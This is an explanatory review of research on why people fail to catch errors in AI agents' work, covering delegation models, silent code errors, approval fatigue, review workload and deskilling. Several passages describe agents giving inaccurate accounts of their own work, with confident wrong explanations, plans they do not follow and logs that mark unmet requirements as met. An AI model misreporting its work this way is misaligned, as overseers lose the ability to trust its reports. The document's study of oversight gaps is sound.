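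The drop is bigger for people who can hardly check. With a checking skill of 0.1, a worker who scores 0.73 on doing the task with little effort still does it by hand. One who scores 0.71 hands it over unverified, and her success rate is 65% instead of 75%. Making the AI better can extend this loss to more workers. If it is right 70% of the time instead of 65%, the score below which poor checkers delegate rises from 0.72 to 0.86, so some who had been doing the work at 75% now accept the AI's 70%. Poor checkers who had already delegated everything gain five percentage points.

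The model is interesting because it includes no cognitive bias, but it rests on strong assumptions. The worker knows the AI's accuracy and maximizes her own payoff. All tasks are equally hard, each output is either right or wrong, and extra checking brings diminishing returns. The institution also has more at stake than the worker. If their interests matched, access to AI could never make her work less valuable to the institution. Huang and colleagues also chose the numbers to make the thresholds easy to see.

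The model's prediction of losses is more robust than its prediction of a sudden switch to delegation. When the researchers added a penalty that grows with the share of work delegated, people moved gradually from manual work to delegation, but some still did worse with AI. Even in the basic model, only the decision to delegate changes suddenly. Among people who already delegate everything, checking rises smoothly from zero as skill improves. Their position is closer to that of a manager who receives a finished budget, so the model doesn't predict that she will suddenly stop checking.

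The paper also shows how to estimate its model's quantities from real data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician working alone was right in 44.7% of cases, the clinician with AI in 39.5%, and the AI alone in 36.8%. Huang and colleagues say this demonstrates the method but doesn't validate the model's causal claims.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform to decide which applicants for a software job to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international skills survey that had measured each person's ability, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

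Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a "good AI" that was right for about 85% of applicants, a "bad AI" that was right for about 75%, a perfect predictor, or no AI. He told the recruiters what accuracy to expect. Each recruiter judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned AI, if they had one, getting feedback after every decision. The main results come from the next 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. He excluded 19 people who failed an attention check.

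Recruiters with the better algorithm followed it more often and spent less time on each application. They also opened fewer parts of the applications, though that difference was less clear. Their judgments were worse than those of recruiters with the 75% algorithm on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm also made the right decision more often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. On average, recruiters with either algorithm did better than those with no AI, and those with the perfect predictor did best.

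The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to an AI's accuracy. Going from a 25% to a 15% error rate cuts the number of errors to catch by 40%, and the recruiters responded roughly as the checking condition predicts. It is weaker evidence that a better AI makes decisions worse, because the two algorithms may have made different kinds of mistakes, and the less accurate one's may have been easier to spot. The benefit of the worse AI also came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from its advice. Both error rates are far above those at which the invented reviewer would stop checking, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when errors are rare.

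### Errors that are too rare to notice

Even a reviewer who keeps looking may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this most thoroughly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumors in scans, and call it the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an early experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% when half the images contained a target to 30% when 1% did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner and need more convincing before they say a target is there. Their ability to distinguish targets from harmless objects seems to stay about the same.

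The effect occurs among experts doing real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a setting where cancers were common. A news summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, gives the miss rates as 30% in the clinic and 12% in the later session. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic even though they presumably had more reason to care there, because they were reading for real patients.

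Motivation helps somewhat. Kunar and colleagues ran five experiments with people who had no medical training. Emphasizing the medical importance of the search reduced missed cancers, but signing a pledge to do their best did not, although it had worked when people searched for letters. Falsely telling participants that they were missing more cancers than most people made them readier to report one, which reduced their misses but raised their false alarms. It did not make them better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

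Paying people to find targets has also had mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) report online experiments in which people found rarer targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets paid more, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. They cite one earlier study in which higher rewards restored detection of rare targets, and two with contradictory findings. Motivation therefore only partly determines what a reviewer finds. A reviewer with $83,333 riding on each report would have a strong reason to look, but she might still overlook a kind of error she hadn't seen for a year.

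So in the checking condition, the detection rate d can fall along with the error rate p. If the hypothetical reviewer's detection rate dropped from 60% to 45%, she would stop checking below an error rate of about 5.6% instead of 4.2%. Still, the fall in p reduces the value of checking more than the fall in d does. In the early search experiment, targets became fifty times rarer, while the share people found fell by only a quarter, from 93% to 70%. It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to reports, because a wrong salary total has no distinctive shape and finding it may require calculation more than search.

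### Whether better agents cause more harm or less

A more accurate agent makes fewer errors, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more material than they can review, gives the number of undetected errors as volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate). The table applies this formula to 1,000 reports from the invented example, in which the reviewer catches 60% of errors but stops checking once the error rate falls below 4.2%.

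| Agent's error rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Loss to the organization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 40 | $2,000,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| 4% | 40 | 0 | 40 | $2,000,000 |
| 2% | 20 | 0 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 10 | $500,000 |

Lowering the agent's error rate from 5% to 4% doubles the harm because the reviewer stops checking, and the harm doesn't return to its original level until the error rate reaches 2%. Further improvements reduce the harm below that level, even though the over-reliance rate is now 100%. A real department has many reviewers with different stakes, so its losses would probably change more gradually than in this table, and might not rise at all.

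If the reviewer had the organization's full $50,000 at stake, this reversal would not leave the organization worse off overall. She would check until the error rate fell to 0.17%, where skipping a check saves $50 of effort and adds $50 of expected loss. As long as her detection rate held steady, the combined cost of errors and checking could only fall as the agent improved. A better agent can leave the organization worse off only if some other condition holds, such as a gap between the organization's stake and the reviewer's.

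Mistaken beliefs can also lead a reviewer to check too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker with limited time who chooses how much effort to give each project. If she judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI always raises her total output, because she uses the time she saves to take on more projects. If she overrates it, she reduces her effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI lowers her total output. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. A reviewer's mistaken beliefs may be hard to correct once she has stopped checking, since she no longer learns how often the agent is wrong.

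Harm can also rise because the organization uses the agent more. Suppose a department replaces an agent that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, then orders 3,000 reports a year instead of 1,000 because they have become cheap. If reviewers caught 60 of the old agent's 100 errors but catch none of the new agent's 60, more errors get through (60 instead of 40), although each report is less likely to contain an uncaught error. Naito's argument is mainly about places such as patent offices and journals, where outsiders decide how much work arrives. A department that knows it needs to limit its orders can do so.

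An organization may not notice that more errors are getting through, because it usually learns about errors from the ones its reviewers catch. When the error rate of the agent in the table improves from 5% to 4%, reviewers stop checking its work, so recorded errors fall from 30 to zero while the number that get through doubles. A manager would reasonably conclude from this record that the new agent hardly ever makes mistakes, and might give it more important work.

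## Why reviewers who do check still miss errors in agents' work

The hypothetical reviewer in the cost calculations caught 60% of material errors whenever she checked. A real reviewer's catch rate depends on the kind of error and how she checks. Almost anyone will notice if an agent's code crashes or a budget's columns don't add up. With a silent error, the output looks complete and passes routine checks. For example, when the agent counted a team twice, the columns still added up and the total looked plausible.

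### An experiment with silent errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch such errors in an agent's code. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. For each task, the agent wrote a function straight into the file, and the participant could then read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. Before handing it in, they had to run automatic checks and get a pass. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

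In each round, the agent produced three functions. One was correct and passed the checks. Another also passed but had a silent error, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or went wrong in an unusual case. The third visibly failed the checks, and a comment beside the result described what was wrong. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors for which there was a usable result (39%).

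One silent error was in a billing function that should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. Suppose a participant tests it on a member with a $50 approved charge and a $30 cancelled one. The faulty function returns the correct total of $50, so this reasonable test misses the error. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero but the function still returns $50. A test can reveal an error only if correct and faulty code would give different results on it, so the participant needs some idea of what might be wrong before choosing the test. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily help.

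Nine of the 12 participants who received this error fixed it, which made it the easiest of the six. The hardest was in a function that merges overlapping class times in the same room. The agent's version also merged classes that ran back to back, and only one participant in 12 fixed the error. The 39% is an average over the six errors the researchers chose, so another six could have given a very different figure.

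### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases. In 65, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 40, they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence of the error. They recognized the error in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors in other ways, such as reading through the code, for a total of 28.

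The same figures show where the other 43 errors got past them.

| What the participant did | Silent errors missed |
| --- | --- |
| Made no check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence without recognizing the error | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |

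Only six of the 43 misses came from people who made no extra check, so requiring one could have prevented at most those six. An organization that logged review activity would have recorded the other 37 as reviewed. In nine cases, the participant already had the evidence but either didn't see what it meant or couldn't repair the code.

A manager reviewing a budget can make the same mistake. If the agent listed a team twice and she adds up the salary column again, she gets the agent's total, because the column includes the duplicate. Comparing the budget's headcount with the payroll's would expose the problem, but she has to think to do it.

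Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who delegates to agents every day may therefore be no better at reviewing their work, and could get worse if delegating erodes her knowledge of the subject.

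Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones, so an organization would find it hard to tell by observing reviewers whether they were really evaluating the work.

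### Confidence, warnings and feedback

Participants who missed errors were usually confident that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether participants had fixed the error or missed it.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and one said the opposite. But a person who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more careful than someone who gave low ones. An approver probably learns little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure, and might learn slightly more by asking whether she checked this report more carefully than usual.

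A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, though the difference remained when they adjusted for task difficulty. Chance probably exaggerated the drop. If the warning had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly the level seen when the silent error came before the visible failure in a round, which was about 39%.

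Participants improved more after feedback on their own mistakes. After the first round, they saw the results for their three solutions. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in that round (28%), and they fixed 18 of 35 in the next (51%). They made extra checks about as often as before, in roughly 92% of cases, but when a relevant check revealed the error, they recognized it more often, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Practice may explain part of the gain, and the study can't separate its effect from that of feedback because every participant received feedback. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

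Office reviewers might do better or worse than these participants. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, and reviewers might check a real budget more carefully. But the participants had good reason to be suspicious, since two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. They were also checking functions short enough to read in full.

### Showing reviewers what the agent did

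If reviewers don't know where to look for errors, showing them more of the agent's work might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser for tasks such as comparing prices.

In the first study, participants saw the standard display, which was a log containing the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and made an estimate instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right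 answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the browser showed only two.

The second study tested shorter displays, which the researchers built by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

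Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still misread one price, and a flowchart shows the order but not the mistake. But participants also struggled when a display showed too little of the process. With the specification, they went back to the full log more often and took longer.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log, linking each requirement and assumption to highlighted passages in the log and the screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard log and four with the new display. Two answers in each set were wrong. The table's counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the published averages.

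| | Standard log | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when they had the standard log. The study had too few participants to rule out a real improvement, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.

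The new display probably saved time because its links took people straight to the relevant evidence. The evidence, however, was what the agent had found, and the ticks followed the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these prominent ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easiest to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One remarked that he or she could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. (Participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed any difference between the displays.)

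### Shortcuts that reviewers use

Reviewers can't verify everything in a long report, so they look for signs that the work is good. These signs are often reasonable for judging a colleague's work but less reliable for judging an agent's.

Reviewers may take fluent prose as a sign that an analysis is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people did this with ChatGPT's answers. Polished writing from a human author at least suggests that someone spent time on the report, but a language model can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one. Tone can matter too. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which 199 people saw six factual questions and a chatbot's answer to each, half of them wrong. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot used a warm style with emojis than a neutral one.

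The same experiment shows how little people may use citations. The chatbot's prepared answers included working links to sources, and participants could also search the web, but the chatbot's links made up only 1% of the pages they visited, excluding other AI tools. Some participants checked every answer and others never checked, depending more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. A reviewer who is reassured by references without opening them won't notice that the sources might not support the claims, or might not exist. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment had caught an AI citing a nonexistent article, and said it "snapped me out of it."

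Opening a source doesn't always reveal an error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answer to match the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a participant who searched the web could easily find the same mistake and take it for confirmation.

Software developers can also judge code by whether it passes its tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. They found developers treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A participant in the Python experiment did the same, despite the warning in the instructions. Passing tests show only that the code works in the cases someone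 thought to test. If the agent also writes the tests, it can repeat its misunderstanding in them. For example, if it wrongly assumes that refunds should be ignored, it may write a test that expects $50 for the member who is owed nothing, and its code will pass. Another participant in the experiment asked the agent for tests and then ran them, which can work well if the person understands what the tests leave out.

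Five of the developers relied on the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. The plan is short and in plain English, so it's much easier to review than the code, and reviewers can reasonably reject work because the plan is bad. But the agent writes the plan before it starts and may not follow it. One developer said that agents sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. Another found that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and that it was just as confident when it was wrong. A reviewer might well read in the budget plan that the agent will count each team once, even if it later doesn't.

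Dhanorkar and colleagues describe why the developers wanted shortcuts. The agents produced a lot of code, and the developers found it hard to follow because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to change just a font size. After asking an agent to fix one problem, the developers felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm.

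### Approval fatigue

Many agents also stop during a task to ask for permission, for example before running a command or deleting a file. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when people answer so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are inattentive, because most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything put in front of them. (A person may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which is less likely with a routine command.)

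Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits approval fatigue, although testers who had answered 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who had answered only a few. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

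The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so developers might be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize how badly people do, because it published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default. Even so, manual approval would have to improve considerably from a 13.6% catch rate to be a reliable safeguard.

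People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

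Anthropic interprets the increase in automatic approval among experienced users as a change of method, in which they stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible for some of them, but people interrupt an agent for many reasons. In 32% of a large sample of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. The increase may also be partly due to users dropping out, since people who found the agent unreliable probably gave up before their 750th session.

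Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how many errors these users caught. A manager who approves one budget a year is also in a different position from someone answering dozens of requests in an afternoon, though her job will become more like the testers' if her department starts sending her several agent-written reports a day.

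## How job roles, workload and lost skills weaken review

Most of the experiments so far tested reviewers outside their organizations. In a real job, someone decides what to call the agent, how many of its reports each reviewer gets, and whether reviewers still do any of the analysis themselves. Those decisions may affect how well they review.

### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies give their AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organization chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether describing an agent as an employee makes managers check its work less carefully. They found no effect on average.

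The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analyzed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the introduction. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

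The main measure of accuracy was F1, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors) with recall (the share of the real errors that she flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a document has ten errors and a manager flags six items, four of which are errors, her precision is 67%, her recall is 40% and her F1 is 0.50. She can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one error she is sure about.

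Managers in the AI tool group had an average F1 of 0.48, and the averages for the other two groups were almost identical. Given the margin of error, the "AI employee" label is unlikely to have lowered the average F1 by more than about 0.04. The label also had no statistically significant average effect on requests for further review or on whom managers held responsible.

Among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their charts, the label did seem to matter.

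| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | Agents on the chart: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
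| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

A manager who expects the AI to take more of the blame may feel she has less at stake in each check. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the practice to naming a spreadsheet Steve, which might lead a person to start thinking that Steve made the mistake.

The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. Nearly everyone asked for another reviewer when it was free, so the researchers also tested a version that tied requests to rewards. A manager who asked gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Wiles describes the managers who asked as "kicking it down the road." But managers caught only about 40% of the errors on average, so asking was usually the right choice. In the subgroup, managers' requests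 matched their performance more closely when the AI was labeled an employee. The managers who asked may have been avoiding work, or they may have realized that they hadn't reviewed the documents well. Either way, the organization benefits only if the next reviewer does the checking that the first one didn't do.

There are several reasons to treat the subgroup result as a lead to follow up. If 23% of the 813 managers were in the subgroup, only about 60 of them were assigned to each label. The researchers randomized the labels but could not randomize where managers worked. Organizations with agents on their organization charts tended to be larger, and their managers tended to be less senior. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, the technology industry and daily use of AI did not reproduce the pattern, but some other difference still could. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing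 and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), doesn't mention the subgroup, and the full analysis plan isn't public. The paper is also marked preliminary.

The introductions differed in how long the AI had reportedly been in use, as well as in its label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while managers introduced to ALEX-3 read that it had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less because it seemed established.

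Accounts of the study often leave out its finding that the overall differences were insignificant. BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, as if this were true of managers in general. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), gives no percentage but also presents the drop in errors found as a general result. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* includes the insignificant finding but adds that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. On average, though, their accuracy was no better with the human's drafts than with the AI tool's.

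The survey also suggests that managers can misjudge how well they review. In organizations with agents on the organization chart, 66% of managers said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. Yet managers in these organizations were the ones whose accuracy fell when the author was an AI employee.

### When an organization stands behind the AI

Another explanation for the result, from HCAMag, is that managers assume their organization wouldn't have assigned them a bad agent. If so, staff could scrutinize any tool their employer provides less than one they find themselves.

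Researchers have yet to produce the evidence needed to establish whether an organization's backing makes people scrutinize an AI system's output less, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). The paper reviewed research relevant to AI systems that people use through an organization, such as a company's service chatbot or an employer's internal knowledge tool. Most of the studies it found involved other settings, such as trivia questions and simulated advice.

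Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that the research often doesn't distinguish: skepticism (realizing that an answer might be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A manager might doubt an agent's incorrect salary total but sign the budget anyway because she has no time to check. Or she might compare the total with an outdated payroll file and miss the error. In both cases she relies on it, and a reminder to be skeptical wouldn't have helped. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. If people accepted more wrong answers from an employer's chatbot, a study that measured only reliance couldn't show whether they had failed to doubt the answers or to check them properly.

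The closest evidence on an institution's endorsement points the other way. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of chatbot answers, about half of them wrong, and asked whether they would follow the advice. The researchers wrote four versions of each answer: one was neutral, one cited what most health workers in the area did, one told a story about a fellow health worker, and one cited the health department's guidelines. The table combines routine and ambiguous questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

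| Voice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story about a fellow health worker | 34 of 36 (94%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| What most health workers nearby do | 20 of 29 (69%) | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Neutral | 18 of 33 (55%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Health department | 2 of 25 (8%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |

In interviews, some workers said that the department's formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. The friendly voice had the opposite effect. One worker accepted a false claim that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't get it later. She had never heard of the rule, but she thought it might be an update because a colleague had supposedly given the same advice.

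The sample was small, and nobody used a working chatbot. The workers also averaged 15 years' experience, and the test questions came from the government's own training materials. Wrong advice presented as the department's was therefore probably easier to recognize, because it contradicted the workers' official training. A manager has no training manual that gives next year's correct salary total, so an official seal on the agent's budget might well make her less careful.

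The health workers also liked the safest voice, the health department's, the least. In side-by-side comparisons, 53 of the 61 workers chose the chatbot that told stories about colleagues over the alternative they saw, and only 11 chose the health department's. An organization that chose a chatbot by staff preference would have chosen the one whose mistakes the workers almost always accepted.

### More drafts for the same reviewers

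Agents can multiply the number of drafts without giving reviewers more time. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for ten reports. If agents increase the number of reports to 30, she can spend 20 minutes on each, or spend an hour on ten and approve the other 20 unread.

The best measurements of this come from software, because public code repositories record who reviewed what. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analyzed pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026.

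By the end, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Throughout, a human other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. Oversight of ordinary contributors had hardly changed, judged only by whether a review took place.

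By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024 on pull requests with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on the others. Multiplying those rates by the growth in code suggests that the total number of comments had stayed the same or risen by up to 30%. This estimate is rough because it combines the growth in a typical contributor's output with comment rates for all the code. The result is about what one would expect if the amount of code had tripled while reviewers' time had barely grown.

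Bodkin and colleagues separately examined 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. The share of these pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 50% to below 30%, but it fell less, to about 40%, in repositories that were active throughout. The researchers defined these accounts by volume, so some of the automation may not have involved AI.

Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line without missing more errors. AI-written code may contain more routine material that needs no comment, or fewer small faults to point out. Reviewers may also discuss changes elsewhere, or let an automated reviewer handle the simple points. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention." The finding supports their own proposal that AI companies should make developers explain their work to auditors.

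Other studies of code review give a less worrying picture. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests got less review than people's did, but the gap was narrowing. The median time before someone merged an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. Projects that merged some work without review also seemed to choose what to skip. They left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of their bug fixes. This is a sensible way to use limited time if the changes that people skip really are the safer ones. (Tests may be a poor choice, because a faulty test can hide errors in the rest of the code.)

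*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than pull requests from people. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the decline that Bodkin and colleagues measured, because they counted comments per line. A large pull request can draw more comments than a small one even if most of its lines get none. More comments can also mean that the code was confusing or had more wrong with it.

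These findings probably apply only partly to budgets and research reports. Software teams have a strong tradition of review, and their tools make it easy to see when nobody has looked at a change. A finance department may have only a signature at the end of the report, and a signature doesn't show how long the signer spent reading.

### Losing the skill to check

Even with enough time, a reviewer needs to know how to recognize a mistake. In the Python experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent errors than beginners. If people stop doing a task because an agent does it, they may gradually become worse at reviewing the agent's work.

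The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that began using an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI, 795 in the three months before the centers introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

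That is a large drop in three months, and it measures what doctors found without AI help rather than how they felt about their skills. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed when the AI arrived. The patients were different people, and the choice of who got the AI was not random. The centers also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI. Doctors may therefore have been busier, and a heavier workload could produce the same drop as lost skill.

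A randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Bodkin and colleagues report that using the assistant impaired developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Reviewers of an agent's code need those reading and debugging skills. The experiment shows people failing to acquire a skill, but it doesn't show experts losing one. An organization that gives all its junior analysts' work to agents may therefore have trouble finding competent reviewers in ten years, even if its current reviewers keep their skills.

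Much of the other evidence is self-reported. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. As Blanchard and colleagues note, workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. The survey didn't test anyone's ability to think critically, though researchers often cite it as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. Someone with good reason to trust an AI on a simple task might think about it less and still be able to think critically when necessary. The survey also can't show whether the confidence in AI or the reduced critical thinking came first.

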